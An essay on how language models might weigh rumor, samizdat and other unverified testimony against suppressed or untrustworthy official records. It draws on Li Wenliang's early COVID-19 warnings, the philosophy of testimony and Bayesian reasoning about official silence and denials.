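# How Language Models Should Weigh Unverified Testimony When Official Records Are Suppressed

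## The problem and the terms it needs

Where a government censors the press and closes its files, the first news of a famine, massacre or epidemic often comes from people without official authority. Witnesses tell friends, who repeat the story until someone types it up and passes around copies. Some of these accounts turn out to be accurate and others garbled or false, and decades may pass before anyone can check. Historians and journalists have long had to decide how far to trust such material. The same problem now arises for language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which learn from very large bodies of text to predict what comes next. When a user asks about a hidden event, the model's answer gives the unofficial accounts some weight, whether or not anyone has considered how much they deserve.

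The first weeks of the COVID-19 epidemic are a small example of this difficulty, and a useful one because, unusually, most of the truth came out within a month.

### Li Wenliang's messages

On 30 December 2019, Li Wenliang, an eye doctor at Wuhan Central Hospital, wrote to a group of his medical school classmates on WeChat. China's National Supervisory Commission, the state's anti-corruption agency, later reconstructed the exchange in a report on questions the public had raised about Li, which the official news agency Xinhua published as *关于群众反映的涉及李文亮医生有关情况调查的通报* (2020). At 5:43 pm he posted that there were seven confirmed cases of SARS from the Huanan fruit and seafood market, and that the patients were isolated in his hospital's emergency department. (SARS, severe acute respiratory syndrome, killed 774 people in 2002 and 2003.) He attached a picture of a laboratory result and an eleven-second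 video of a lung scan. At 6:42 pm he added that a coronavirus infection was now certain and that the virus's type was still being determined. He asked his classmates to warn their families and to keep the news to themselves.

Screenshots of Li's messages spread across the country. On 1 January the Wuhan police announced that they had dealt with eight people for "spreading rumors," and national news outlets repeated the warning. The Congressional Research Service's chronology, *COVID-19 and China*, leaves open whether Li was one of the eight. On 3 January Li signed a letter of reprimand at a police station. In the letter, translated by the advocacy group Human Rights in China, the police accuse him of "untrue statements" about seven cases of SARS but do not mention the follow-up message he sent an hour after making that claim. Li fell ill the following week and died of COVID-19 on 7 February.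 On 19 March the Supervisory Commission called the reprimand improper, and within hours the police retracted it and apologized, according to Sixth Tone's *Wuhan Police Apologize for Punishing Coronavirus Whistleblower* (2020).

Li knew less than his first message suggests. From intensive care, he told the reporter Han Qian that he had heard of the cases from colleagues and did not know when the hospital had admitted the patients or how it was treating them (韩谦, 2020, *受训诫的武汉医生*, "The Reprimanded Wuhan Doctor"). The laboratory result had come from Ai Fen, the head of the emergency department, whom he did not know personally. She had circled the word "SARS" in red and sent an image of the result to a former classmate and some colleagues that afternoon.

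The result was wrong. An investigation by the Chinese news organization Caixin, *How Early Signs of a SARS-Like Virus Were Spotted, Spread, and Throttled* (2020), traced it to a false positive at a Beijing laboratory, perhaps because the laboratory had a limited gene database or did not retest. The patient had a new virus that shares 79.6% of its genome sequence with the SARS virus, according to *A pneumonia outbreak associated with a new coronavirus of probable bat origin*. In *The species Severe acute respiratory syndrome-related coronavirus*, Gorbalenya, Baker and colleagues (2020) placed the two viruses in one species but treated them as distinct, and noted that the new one seemed to spread differently and cause a different range of illness.

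"SARS" was the wrong diagnosis, though it served quite well as a warning. "Seven" was too low for the city as a whole, since the Wuhan health commission announced 27 cases the next day. Li told Han that the first message was "not quite accurate." But he was right about what his classmates, most of them front-line doctors, needed to know, which was that a dangerous coronavirus had reached the hospitals and they should protect themselves. The health commission's bulletin had a more accurate count, but it also stated that investigators had found no clear sign of transmission between people and no infected medical staff. Chinese authorities did not publicly confirm that either had occurred until 20 January. A reader who trusted the bulletin over Li because it was official would have been misled on the point that mattered most.

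Chinese officials never fully settled on a view of Li's messages. An official involved in the investigation told reporters that Li had forwarded them without verification and that part of their content did not fully match reality, but China Daily also quotes the official as saying they helped disease control. The South China Morning Post's *Coronavirus 'rumour' crackdown by Wuhan police slammed by China's top court* reports that a judge writing on the Supreme People's Court's social media account went further, suggesting that the public might have been fortunate to believe the "rumour" and put on masks.

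### What the terms mean

Testimony is a person telling others that something is so. The word covers more than evidence in court. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* points out that much of what people know about history, science and politics comes from the say-so of others. A rumor is an unverified claim that has passed through many people without official backing. Li's message was testimony when he sent it under his own name to people who knew him. It became a rumor as strangers forwarded a screenshot that, he complained, took his words out of context.

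Scholars' definitions of rumor leave open whether it is true. DiFonzo and Bordia (2007), in *Rumor, Gossip and Urban Legends*, define rumors as "unverified and instrumentally relevant information statements in circulation," which arise when a situation is unclear or threatening and help people make sense of it and manage the risk. The sociologist Tamotsu Shibutani, in the encyclopedia entry *Rumor*, explicitly states that such reports may turn out to be true or false. "Unverified" therefore describes how far a report has been checked, not whether the event took place.

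Chinese officials often use the word "rumor" differently. Many regulations punish spreading rumors, but, as Abazi (2020) points out in *Truth Distancing*, Chinese law does not define the term. The China Media Project, a research group, finds that officials call a claim an "online rumor" simply because no authoritative agency or Party-led outlet has issued it, even if it is substantially true. When police call a claim a rumor in a notice, they may therefore mean only that it was not authorized.

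Rumor differs from gossip, misinformation and propaganda. Open for Debate's *The Epistemology of Rumours* (2024) distinguishes gossip, which concerns people's private lives, from rumors, which tend to deal with matters of public concern. Misinformation is false information, whatever the speaker believes, so a rumor that proves true was never misinformation. Propaganda is material that a government, party or other organization spreads to shape opinion, and it can be accurate. According to Shibutani, denials and threats of prosecution rarely stop a rumor, but convincing people that the enemy has a powerful propaganda machine seems to work. They can then dismiss any inconvenient report as propaganda without the evidence that should be required.

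Two other kinds of testimony, samizdat and oral testimony, leave a more durable trace. Samizdat is writing that people copy and pass on privately to escape state censorship. The name combines the Russian root for "self" with a word for publishing, and the practice took shape in the Soviet Union after Stalin's death before spreading to other Communist countries, according to the University of Toronto Libraries' *About Samizdat*. Authors couldn't control where their texts went, just as Li couldn't control the screenshot. Oral testimony is a spoken account that an interviewer records from a witness or from someone who heard a witness.

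An official record, by contrast, is a document, statistic or statement that a state body issues or holds. The definition includes "holds" because a record can exist without being public. On the afternoon of 30 December, the Wuhan health commission had already sent hospitals an urgent notice about unexplained pneumonia, meant only for them. Someone leaked it within twelve minutes. Without the leak, a member of the public could have honestly said that no record confirmed the story, even though every hospital in the city had received one.

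Suppression means systematically withholding, falsifying or destroying records, or punishing those who publish them. Several forms of it occurred in Wuhan within three days. Caixin reports that on 1 January a provincial health official telephoned a genomics company and ordered it to stop testing samples from the city and destroy those it had. On 3 January the National Health Commission forbade institutions to publish anything about the disease, and Li signed his reprimand the same day.

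### How testimony reaches a language model

Testimony reaches a language model through its training text, the documents a search system retrieves for a question, and the user's messages.

Training adjusts a model's internal numbers until the model predicts its training text well. The trained model tends to continue text in certain ways, often with no reliable record of who made a claim, when, or on what grounds. Censorship has already affected which text is available before training begins. National outlets repeated the police warning of 1 January, while Ai Fen's first-person account disappeared from a magazine's website the day it was published and survived only because readers kept copies. Unless the developer corrects for repetition, a bulletin that a hundred newspapers reprint counts many times, while a deleted article may not count at all.

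Retrieval gives the model more information by supplying whole passages, often with a date and a publisher's name. The health commission's bulletin and a transcript of Li's screenshot might appear together, and experiments are needed to find out which one shapes the answer. A user's own report usually comes with much less information. If someone writes that their aunt, a nurse in Wuhan, says the wards are full, the model has only that sentence and perhaps the rest of the conversation. The user may be relaying a phone call, repeating a post or making it up.

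A model ordinarily cannot question the witness. Journalists did so in Wuhan, and it helped a great deal. Before publishing on the morning of 31 December, the Chinese news outlet Yicai called the health commission's public hotline and confirmed that the leaked notices were genuine. The World Health Organization's headquarters learned of the outbreak from a machine translation of Yicai's story posted on ProMED, a disease-alert service. Han asked Li directly whether the first message had been accurate, and Li's answer made clear which part was accurate and which was not. A model with a search tool can look for more documents, and any chatbot can ask the user, "Did you see this yourself?", but the witness who matters may be dead, in hiding, or known only through a copy of a copy.

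### Bayes' rule and calibration

Probability theory gives a compact way to say how far a piece of testimony should move an estimate. It is easiest to use with odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. Bayes' rule then reads:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds that a claim is true before the evidence comes in, and the posterior odds are the odds after. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false.

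In an invented example, a listener initially thinks there is a 5% chance that a local hospital is treating a cluster of dangerous pneumonia, so the prior odds are 1 to 19. A doctor at the hospital then warns friends that there is a cluster. Suppose such a warning would come 40% of the time if there were a cluster and 2% of the time if there were none. The likelihood ratio is 40 ÷ 2 = 20, which raises the odds to 20 to 19, or a probability of about 51%. That is high enough to justify wearing a mask but too low to justify stating flatly that the cluster exists. If the false-alarm rate were 20% instead of 2%, the ratio would be 2 and the probability only about 10%. Most disputes about unofficial testimony are ultimately about this false-alarm rate, meaning how often people would say something if it were not true.

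The rule also explains how Li could be wrong about SARS and right about the danger. If a limited database caused the mistake, the laboratory's test might have returned "SARS" for both the old virus and a close relative. The likelihood ratio between those two viruses would then be near 1, so the result could not distinguish them, but it would still be strong evidence for either one over an ordinary winter pneumonia. One message can deserve high confidence in its general claim and low confidence in its details, and a single verdict on the whole message loses that distinction.

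Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence in its claims matches the share of those claims that are true. If a well-calibrated model assigns 70% confidence to each of a hundred claims, about seventy should be true. Checking this requires knowing which claims were true, and a state that hides its files withholds that information.

### Two ways to go wrong

One error is to dismiss true testimony because no record confirms it. The Wuhan police made this error, or at least acted as if they had. The reasoning assumes that a record would exist and be accessible if the testimony were true, but that assumption is unjustified when officials suppress records.

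The opposite error is to believe false testimony because the state cannot be trusted. An interviewee in *What do we believe in*, a study of rumors during the outbreak in China, recalled a story that auxiliary police had confiscated vegetables donated to Wuhan's residents. She said the officers had been helping to unload them, and that people believed the story "because they always hated the auxiliary police." Her correction is also testimony. A record of official lying is a good reason to discount the next official denial, but it does not by itself make a particular accusation true, because people who hate the police may tell such stories whether or not the police took anything. Open for Debate recounts that people in South Africa feared HIV testing programs were a cover for agents of the old apartheid regime to spread the disease. The rumor was false, although the distrust had a basis because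 that regime had run a biological weapons program.

Both errors can kill people, sometimes in the same place. During the West African Ebola outbreak of 2013 to 2016, rumors of strange deaths circulated long before patients began arriving for care, and anyone who waited for clinic figures lost that time. There were also rumors that medics were stealing bodies to sell the organs, and families who believed these rumors kept their sick at home. A model that gave all unofficial reports more weight would do better with the first rumors and worse with the second. To do better with both, it needs a way to tell them apart.

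## Whether rumor counts as evidence

The question of which rumors to believe depends on an older question about why anyone should believe something merely because another person says it. By the 1760s philosophers had two opposing answers to the older question, and the modern dispute about rumor grew out of them.

### Trust in ordinary speakers

The philosopher David Hume thought in *Of Miracles* (1748) that people learn to trust testimony from experience. He accepted that human life depends on other people's reports, but held that witnesses deserve belief only because "we are accustomed to find a conformity" between what they say and what is so. A listener who has checked many reports and found most of them true expects the next one to be true too. Philosophers now call this view reductionism, because it reduces the authority of testimony to that of perception, memory and inference.

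Thomas Reid, a minister and professor in Scotland, disagreed. In *An Inquiry into the Human Mind on the Principles of Common Sense* (1764), he held that people are born with a "principle of credulity," a disposition to trust what others tell them. He argued that if this trust came from reasoning and experience, it would grow as they do, but children trust without limit and adults have to learn to resist doing so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a modern version as a default rule that, under normal conditions, a hearer may properly accept what a speaker asserts unless the hearer has a special reason to object. For example, a driver may normally accept a stranger's directions to a gas station.

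In *Testimony* (1992), C.A.J. Coady tried to show that Hume's reduction fails. Lipton (1998), in *The Epistemology of Testimony*, thinks that one part of the attack succeeds. Hume relied on what people in general have observed, but nobody knows what other people have observed except through their testimony, so the argument is circular. Any one person has checked far too few reports to support everything that person reasonably believes. Coady also argued that a listener cannot look for a link between expertise and accuracy without first relying on testimony about who the experts are.

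Coady's boldest claim was that Hume's view is incoherent because it implies we could discover that all testimony is false. If all testimony were false, nobody could learn what words mean. Lipton replies that Hume never needed this possibility. People contradict each other, so their statements cannot all be false, but we can still ask for independent grounds to believe each one.

I think Coady is right that nobody could build up trust from scratch, but this settles little about rumor. The default rule is meant for simple exchanges about easily known matters, where the speaker has little motive to deceive, such as giving directions to a gas station. A story about a secret massacre is very different. Lipton also complains that Coady says little about how people tell reliable testimony from unreliable, and that his account would make them too gullible. Default trust doesn't help a model choose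 between two contradictory documents.

### Rumor as a misfire

C.A.J. Coady did not extend his defense of testimony to rumor. His "Pathologies of Testimony" (2006) treats rumor as a misfire of the normal process. He writes that a rumor "can arise from the merest speculation," and that the person repeating it often has no competence in the matter and may know it. If testimony requires even minimal authority, much rumor does not qualify. He also worries that people embellish rumors to improve the story. Dentith's *Have You Heard?* (2013) quotes and criticizes Coady's paper.

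Whether rumor counts as testimony is partly a matter of definition, and it does not settle whether rumor is evidence. Smoke, for example, is evidence of fire although it asserts nothing. A more serious objection is that rumor may be speculation. If people would have started guessing that the leader was ill whether or not he was, their guess is almost no evidence about his health.

Cuonzo (2026), in *Finding Truth Behind Backs and Through Grapevines*, reaches a similar verdict from how people phrase rumors. They say "I heard that" or "I'm not certain, but," so nobody along the chain takes responsibility for the claim being true. Cuonzo concludes that we should believe a rumor only weakly until evidence arrives.

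It can still be acceptable to pass on a rumor. In Cuonzo's example, a teacher named Pat is about to enter a building when a stranger says that someone else heard there was an active shooter inside. Pat has no other evidence, but sees a colleague walking toward the door. Cuonzo thinks Pat is obliged to warn her. Pat can do so honestly by saying that the report is a rumor, so that the colleague learns both of the possible danger and how little Pat knows about it.

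### The survival argument

The best-known defense of rumor comes from another philosopher, David Coady. David Coady (2006), in *Rumour Has It*, calls rumors an "important and irreplaceable source of justified belief and knowledge." The core of the argument is that a rumor has survived a test, and it runs roughly as follows:

1. A claim becomes a rumor only after passing through many people. A second-hand account is not yet a rumor.
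2. Each of those people could have declined to repeat it. All else being equal, a rumor is more likely to survive and spread if the people spreading it are reliable.
3. So if a rumor reaches you, that is some evidence that many people found it plausible, including many reliable people.
4. That, in turn, is some evidence that it is true.

David Coady later expanded the argument in *What to Believe Now* (2012), where he claims that, except in special circumstances, a rumor deserves more belief the further it spreads. The argument depends mostly on the second premise, and a review of the book in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* lists several reasons to accept that premise. People who pass on a rumor often know something about the subject, their listeners often know them, and they don't want a reputation for repeating nonsense. Some can also check with a separate source.

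Dentith calls the spreading of rumors "rumouring" and regards it as a form of fact-checking, in which "Have you heard?" is a real question. Suppose Ewan has heard that his boss, Cindy, spent a long time in a bedroom with a colleague, Alice, at a party five months ago. He mentions it to Amanda, who knows that Cindy and Alice are now dating. If Amanda says that Cindy was seeing somebody else at the time, Ewan should drop the story. If she remembers seeing Cindy and Alice kiss at the party, the story becomes more credible to both her and Ewan. *Rumor, Trust and Civil Society* likewise observes that people often pass rumors on as questions, hoping that someone will corroborate them.

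Dentith separates this from "rumour-mongering," where the speaker spreads a story without caring whether it is plausible, and perhaps invents or embellishes parts of it. Dentith admits that the listener usually cannot tell the two apart, and leaves it to social scientists to find out how often people embellish or fabricate.

The survival argument depends heavily on its second premise, as a small calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose that a story travels along a single chain of people who judge it separately, and that each repeats a true story with probability 0.6 and a false one with probability 0.5. Each retelling then multiplies the odds that the story is true by 0.6 ÷ 0.5 = 1.2. Ten retellings multiply them by 1.2¹⁰, or about 6.2, so even slightly skeptical hearers make a difference if there are enough of them. If hearers cannot tell true stories from false ones, the odds stay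 the same however many retellings there are. If the false story is more exciting, and hearers repeat it with probability 0.6 and the true one with probability 0.5, ten retellings divide the odds by about 6.2.

The likelihood ratio for the whole rumor also depends on how much more likely the story was to start if it was true than if it was false. C.A.J. Coady's complaint about speculation is about how a rumor starts, and David Coady's argument is about how it is retold, so they don't quite contradict each other. A lucky guess can gain support as well-informed people pass it on, and an eyewitness report can keep most of its value even when ignorant people repeat it, if they don't change it.

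### Where the filter fails

Hearers judge whether a story is plausible, which is different from judging whether it is true. Alexandra (2014), in a review of *What to Believe Now*, argues that David Coady confuses two senses of "plausible," which can mean that a hearer finds a claim believable or that the hearer has good evidence for it. Alexandra's example is the blood libel, the false accusation that Jews murdered Christian children for their rituals. It spread widely among anti-Semitic populations in medieval Europe because it agreed with what they already believed, but its popularity was no reason to believe it. Dentith's definition has the same weakness, since it counts a claim as plausible if it does not conflict with the hearer's other beliefs. When a whole community shares a false belief, members who check it with each other will only find agreement.

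Cuonzo found the same pattern in the Library of Congress's archive of American rumors from the Second World War. In one rumor, the group making a fortune from the war might be Jews or capitalists, depending on whom the hearers disliked. In another, the group working for the enemy might be black Americans or immigrants. If people tell the same story about whichever group is unpopular, hearing it about one group is very weak evidence against that group.

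People also pass on frightening stories they only half believe. This is a problem for the survival argument, because if decent people ought to pass on warnings "just in case," as Cuonzo's argument about Pat suggests, a warning can travel a long way without anyone having thought it likely. *The Psychology of Rumor* (1948), by Gordon Allport and Leo Postman, held that a rumor's strength depends on how important the subject is to people and how ambiguous the evidence is. That formula leaves out whether the rumor is true, and it implies that rumors should spread best where people are least able to check them. *It happened to a friend of a friend* cites studies in which rumors after natural disasters were extremely inaccurate, as people passed on inflated accounts of the damage. Studies of rumor accuracy differ a good deal by setting.

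Reputation is a weaker check among strangers. Open for Debate notes that fear of looking foolish only encourages people to pass on good information when they know who they are talking to, which they often do not online. The post cites a study in which false stories reached up to 100,000 people, while true ones rarely reached more than about 1,000.

I think the most important condition is whether the people who hear a rumor know anything relevant. Consider a rumor that a company is about to close its Leeds office. It passes through the person who renews the lease, the person who orders the stationery and the manager's assistant, and any of them may know something that contradicts it. For this sort of reason, Alexandra accepts that David Coady's claims hold in workplaces. The subject matters to the people discussing it, several of them have pieces of the answer, and they know which colleagues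 are unreliable. Armies can be similar. Yee (2012), in a review of *What to Believe Now*, says the American military worked against rumors about troop movements in the Second World War because they were too accurate and might reach the enemy.

Thousands of people may repeat a rumor that a member of the politburo, the small committee at the top of a ruling communist party, has lost a secret vote. Possibly none of them was in the room or has spoken to anyone who was. They can judge little more than whether the rumor sounds plausible. The few who know the truth have strong reasons to say nothing, so a false version may never be corrected. In the calculation above, the ratio for each retelling is close to 1. The rumor might still be true, and might even have started with a well-placed leak, but its popularity doesn't help determine whether it is true.

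The survival argument can work even under a dictatorship. If a rumor that people in a certain county are starving circulates in that county, it passes through people who can see their own kitchens and their neighbors' fields. Li Wenliang's message went first to doctors, who could compare it with what they saw at work. Once it reached the general public, most of the people forwarding it could add only their alarm. A rumor can therefore gain support while it spreads among people who can check it, then stop gaining support when it spreads beyond them.

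People who could go to prison for repeating a rumor may tell it only to friends they trust, so they still risk their reputations if it is false. But they may also be afraid to ask around, which is what makes rumor reliable in Dentith's account.

Alexandra rejects both the presumption against rumors and David Coady's presumption in their favor, and recommends judging each rumor by how reliable its source is and how well it fits with well-established beliefs. That seems right, but the advice is harder to follow when the source is unknown and the state has influenced which beliefs became established. It then makes sense to ask who would have heard the rumor early, and whether they were in a position to tell if it was false.

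### What a model can see of the checking

A person who hears a rumor at work can often see coworkers check it, but a language model usually gets only the final text. If someone stops a rumor by saying "that can't be right, I was there yesterday," the conversation is unlikely to end up in a training set. From the text alone, a story that fifty knowledgeable people heard without objecting may look the same as one that a single writer overheard on a train.

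Censorship and reprinting affect which stories reach a training set, but they have little to do with whether hearers believed those stories. A rumor that is easy to find today may therefore never have passed the filter that David Coady describes.

Writing a rumor down can make it seem better supported than it was. Dentith quotes Nicholas Herriman's account of leaflets in North Maluku, Indonesia, in 1999 and 2000 that repeated oral rumors about Christian or Muslim enemies. The rumors gained authority by appearing in writing, and the leaflets helped set off communal violence. A model that learns mainly from written text constantly faces this problem. If a writer drops "I heard that" when putting a rumor on paper, the model may have no sign that the claim was ever doubtful.

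David Coady's own book shows how this can happen. It says that Tom Ridge, a former US Secretary of Homeland Security, admitted that the Bush administration had manipulated terror alerts for political advantage. The *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* reviewer traced the claim to a blog post, which said only that Ridge was pushed to raise the alert level just before the 2004 election and saw this as politically motivated. In the memoir that the post describes, Ridge says that two colleagues strongly urged raising the level, that he wondered whether their reasons were political, and that the level stayed where it was. Two professional writers, one after the other, had turned his private doubt into an admission. A model trained on the book but not on the memoir would have learned of an admission that, as far as the reviewer could find, Ridge never made.

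The survival argument applies to a model when the text records how people checked the rumor. A discussion in which several residents reply with what they saw records some of that checking, as does a news story that says whom the reporter called. Without such a record, a model can still estimate from the rumor's content who could have contradicted it. If a story of hunger was common in the county it describes, its survival there is some evidence that it is true, because residents could have contradicted it. The survival of the politburo story is almost no evidence, so the model would need some other reason to believe it.

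A model can also pass rumors on. If it turns "people in the county said" into a plain statement of fact, readers can no longer tell from the answer that the claim is a rumor. Someone may then quote the answer elsewhere, where it will look like one more source supporting the story.

### Prejudice against the speaker

The reasons given so far for discounting a rumor concern the evidence, but people also discount what others say because of who they are. Fricker (2007), in *Testimonial Injustice*, uses that term for cases in which a hearer's prejudice leads them to give a speaker too little credibility. In the central case, the prejudice concerns the speaker's social identity, such as race, class or gender. Fricker's main example is the trial in the novel *To Kill a Mockingbird*. Tom Robinson, a black man in 1930s Alabama, is accused of raping a white girl. Whoever beat her led with the left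 fist, and Robinson's left arm is disabled, but the white jurors cannot bring themselves to believe him. Fricker says that such treatment wrongs a person in their "capacity as a knower."

On this account, a hearer can wrongly doubt a speaker without doing him an injustice. Fricker describes a philosopher who looks up a man's job online, mistakes him for a medic, and so gives too little weight to his views on ethics, which is actually his field. The error is innocent, and even a careless search would not make it a testimonial injustice, because nothing in the hearer's judgment of him is ethically bad.

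Fricker's principle has fairly limited implications for accuracy. It says that hearers should match the credibility they give a speaker to the evidence that the speaker is telling the truth. If a model believes an official over a farmer about the farmer's own harvest only because of their occupations, removing that prejudice should improve its estimates. But the principle gives no reason to believe the farmer beyond the evidence, or to assume that people whom others have ignored are usually right. Discounting a story because it is fifth-hand, or because the speaker gains from it, is not prejudice. A speaker's background can also be relevant, since a farmer is likely to know more about the harvest than about the politburo.

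A minor exchange in the same novel shows that disbelief can be unjust without being inaccurate. A girl asks her neighbor, Miss Maudie, whether the spooky stories about a reclusive man on their street are true. Miss Maudie replies that they are three-quarters "coloured folks" and one-quarter a local gossip. She is right to doubt the stories, which are mostly nonsense, but much of her doubt comes from a prejudice that would have led her to dismiss a true story just as quickly.

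A state can encourage this kind of dismissal on purpose. David Coady (2023), in *Anti-Rumor Campaigns and Conspiracy-Baiting as Propaganda*, argues that rumors owe their bad reputation to a certain kind of propaganda. Many rumors deserve that reputation, so propaganda may not fully explain it, but the argument fits the Wuhan police announcement well. A model trained on the newspapers that repeated the announcement could learn to distrust whatever the police called a rumor, even with no prejudice of its own and no evidence that the claims were false. It would then disregard the witness, even though a program probably cannot wrong anyone in Fricker's sense.

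## What official silence and denial show

How far official silence or a denial should lower belief in a rumor depends on what officials would have said if the rumor were true. On the evening Li Wenliang warned his classmates, any of them could have objected that newspapers would have reported a dangerous pneumonia in the city's hospitals, and none had. The police announcement two days later seemed to give people an even better reason for doubt, because the authorities had now spoken.

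### "I would have heard about it by now"

The philosopher Sandy Goldberg, in *Having wrong assumptions about news coverage* (2022), recalls telling a friend that extreme poverty had fallen a great deal over two decades. The friend confidently denied it, saying he would have heard by now if it were true. Goldberg calls this the "no news shortcut" and thinks it is often sound. For example, anyone who hasn't heard that the Eiffel Tower has collapsed can assume it is still standing. The friend was wrong because the fall in poverty got little news coverage.

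The shortcut relies on what Goldberg calls coverage-reliability, the degree to which one would have heard of an event by now if it had happened. For coverage to be reliable, somebody has to be able to observe the event, competent reporters have to succeed in publishing what they find, and the report has to reach the person doing the reasoning. Goldberg warns that coverage may not be reliable for something like the conditions in a local prison.

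Censorship can make this chain much more likely to fail, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose a massacre has taken place in a country with an open press. A reporter has a 98% chance of finding out and then a 99% chance of publishing the story, which a given reader has a 98% chance of coming across. Multiplying these gives the reader about a 95% chance of hearing about the massacre and a 5% chance of hearing nothing. If censors cut the chance of publication to 10% and change nothing else, the chance of hearing nothing rises to about 90%.

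Now suppose that the reader has heard a rumor of the massacre and thinks it 30% likely to be true. The reader looks for a record or a news report and finds none. Assume that there would never be one if nothing had happened. Bayes' rule then gives:

Open press: (0.30 × 0.05) ÷ (0.30 × 0.05 + 0.70 × 1) ≈ 2%

Censored press: (0.30 × 0.90) ÷ (0.30 × 0.90 + 0.70 × 1) ≈ 28%

If a search finds no reports of the massacre, the reader should almost entirely dismiss the story when the press is open, but barely change their estimate when it is censored. Even under censorship, the silence doesn't make the massacre more likely, since the estimate falls slightly, from 30% to 28%.

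Coverage-reliability, the chance that a source would have reported an event if it had happened, varies by subject, even within one country. A censored newspaper may report a flood the next morning and never report that soldiers shot at a crowd. It also depends on how much time has passed. A day's silence about a distant village means little in any country. If a government falls and historians search its files for twenty years without finding a trace of an alleged massacre, that silence should count heavily against the allegation, unless officials destroyed the files.

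A language model can miss a true report because it appeared in a language that the training text barely covers, or after the developer collected that text. The model also has no list of its training documents to check. Its failure to produce a report of an event is therefore weaker evidence that the event did not happen than a careful archive search that finds nothing.

Goldberg adds that people who hear no news on a subject tend to keep whatever belief comes to mind first. They may also dismiss a reliable report because their favorite outlet didn't carry it.

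### Why rumor counts for more under censorship

The philosopher Axel Gelfert argues that when people cannot count on official sources to tell them what has happened, rumors may carry information they could not get in any other way. He concludes that trust in rumor may reasonably rise as this "coverage-reliability" of official sources falls.

In the calculation above, the same rumor ends at 2% in the country with an open press and 28% in the country with a censored one, although the rumor itself is no better in the second. An open press would probably have reported a true story, so its silence counts against the rumor. A censored press's silence is almost no evidence against it, so a rumor that deserved 3% before the search still deserves about 3% afterward.

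Censorship may also make rumors more or less accurate. People with true news have nowhere else to take it, so more of what circulates privately may be accurate. But nobody can call a reporter or look up a figure, so false stories are harder to stop, which weakens the argument that a rumor's survival is a sign of its truth. Gelfert's trade-off doesn't settle which effect is larger.

Silence can be evidence that an event happened if officials normally publish something and then stop. Suppose a province normally releases its death figures every month, but one winter it does not. If officials would withhold the figures 60% of the time during an epidemic and miss a month 10% of the time for ordinary reasons, the likelihood ratio is 6. Someone who thought an epidemic 30% likely should now think it about 72% likely. The earlier calculation does not apply here because it assumed that the record is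 always absent when nothing has happened.

### What a denial is worth

A denial should lower belief in a rumor only if officials deny false rumors more often than true ones. The four invented governments below each respond to a rumor that a reader thinks is 30% likely to be true.

| How the government behaves | Chance of denial if the rumor is true | Chance of denial if it is false | Belief after a denial | Belief if no denial comes |
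|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seldom denies what is true | 5% | 80% | 3% | 67% |
| Denies false rumors somewhat more often | 60% | 90% | 22% | 63% |
| Denies everything equally | 80% | 80% | 30% | 30% |
| Denies true rumors more often | 90% | 60% | 39% | 10% |

When a government denies every allegation, its denials don't help a reader judge which allegations are true. A particular denial may be honest, but the government would probably have said the same thing if the allegation were true.

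People who distrust a government often go further and treat a denial as confirmation, reasoning that officials would not bother to deny a baseless story. The last row shows that this is possible, but anyone who reasons this way must also accept that a missing denial cuts the estimate, in this case to 10%. The chances of a denial and of no denial are 69% and 31% in that example. The two resulting estimates, weighted by those chances, must average out to the original 30%, so a denial can raise the estimate only if its absence would lower it.

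Someone who treats a denial as a sign of guilt, silence as a cover-up and an admission as proof will believe the claim more strongly whatever officials do. No official response could then count against the claim, so the response officials actually gave cannot be evidence for it.

Which row applies can depend on the subject of the rumor. Chi (2021), in *Addressing the "Elephant in the Room"*, collected 2,008 social media posts that the Chinese authorities had refuted or censored between December 2019 and February 2020. The government preferred to refute rumors without political implications. For example, many local government accounts tried hard to persuade people that drinking alcohol would not protect them from the disease. Officials had little reason to deny this if alcohol worked, so their denial belongs near the top of the table. When the government refuted political rumors, it also used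 censorship. A denial that a hospital is hiding deaths belongs much lower, even if the same office issues it.

Chi's explanation also shows why a missing denial is not an admission. Refuting a rumor means repeating it, which can help it spread, while deleting it avoids that risk. A government might therefore delete a damaging story without comment whether or not it is true. The data cannot show how often the refutations were correct, because Chi sorted the posts by political implications, not by truth.

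### Admissions against interest

Officials usually have little to gain by admitting to something damaging that isn't true. Suppose a government admits to a real massacre only 5% of the time, and to one that never happened 0.1% of the time. An admission is then fifty times as likely if the massacre took place, and it would raise a reader's estimate of the probability that it did from 30% to about 96%.

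The same document can contain both an admission and a denial, and they deserve different weights. An admitted number is often best read as a minimum. Readers of the Wuhan health commission's bulletin, for example, had good reason to believe there were at least 27 cases, because officials had little motive to invent any. Readers had much less reason to believe the bulletin's reassurance about transmission.

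The weight of an official admission depends on whose interests it harms. The national agency that called Li's reprimand improper was criticizing a local police force, which was presumably easier than criticizing itself. A new leader may exaggerate a predecessor's crimes, and a government that wants relief money may exaggerate a drought.

Listeners seem to trust a statement more when it goes against the speaker's interest. Berinsky (2017) studied the rumor that President Obama's health care reform would create "death panels." Citizens across the political spectrum found Republicans credible when they went against their party's interest by speaking out against the rumor.

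### How people in China respond to denials

In *A War of (Mis)Information* (2017), Haifeng Huang tested how rumors and official rebuttals affect public opinion, using two survey experiments on Chinese internet users in 2012 with 631 and 799 participants. Nearly four in five participants were in their twenties, and most had some college education. Each experiment had five groups. A control group saw no rumor, another saw two rumors, and the remaining three saw both rumors with a rebuttal of the first, the second, or both.

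The rumors lowered trust in the government, and people from different backgrounds believed them about equally. Rebuttals generally made people less likely to believe the rumors but often failed to restore their trust. Huang describes one example, which followed a high-speed train collision in Wenzhou, in an article for the political science site Good Authority. According to the rumor, a foreign victim's family had received 30 million euros in compensation, while the families of Chinese victims each got 915,000 yuan, or about $145,000. The government replied that it had treated every victim the same. Participants who read this rebuttal were less likely to believe the rumor, but they were not convinced that the government treats Chinese and foreign citizens equally.

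This isn't necessarily unreasonable, because a denial of one payment is evidence about that payment but only weak evidence of how the government treats foreigners in general. Participants may also have had other reasons for thinking the treatment was unequal.

Huang found that rebuttals could restore trust when they offered detailed, vivid and conclusive evidence, or when they came from a well-known person whom the public saw as independent, such as an outspoken critic of the government. A critic who defends the government is speaking against interest, like the Republicans in Berinsky's study. Such defenders are rare, because critics who regularly defend the government lose their reputation for independence.

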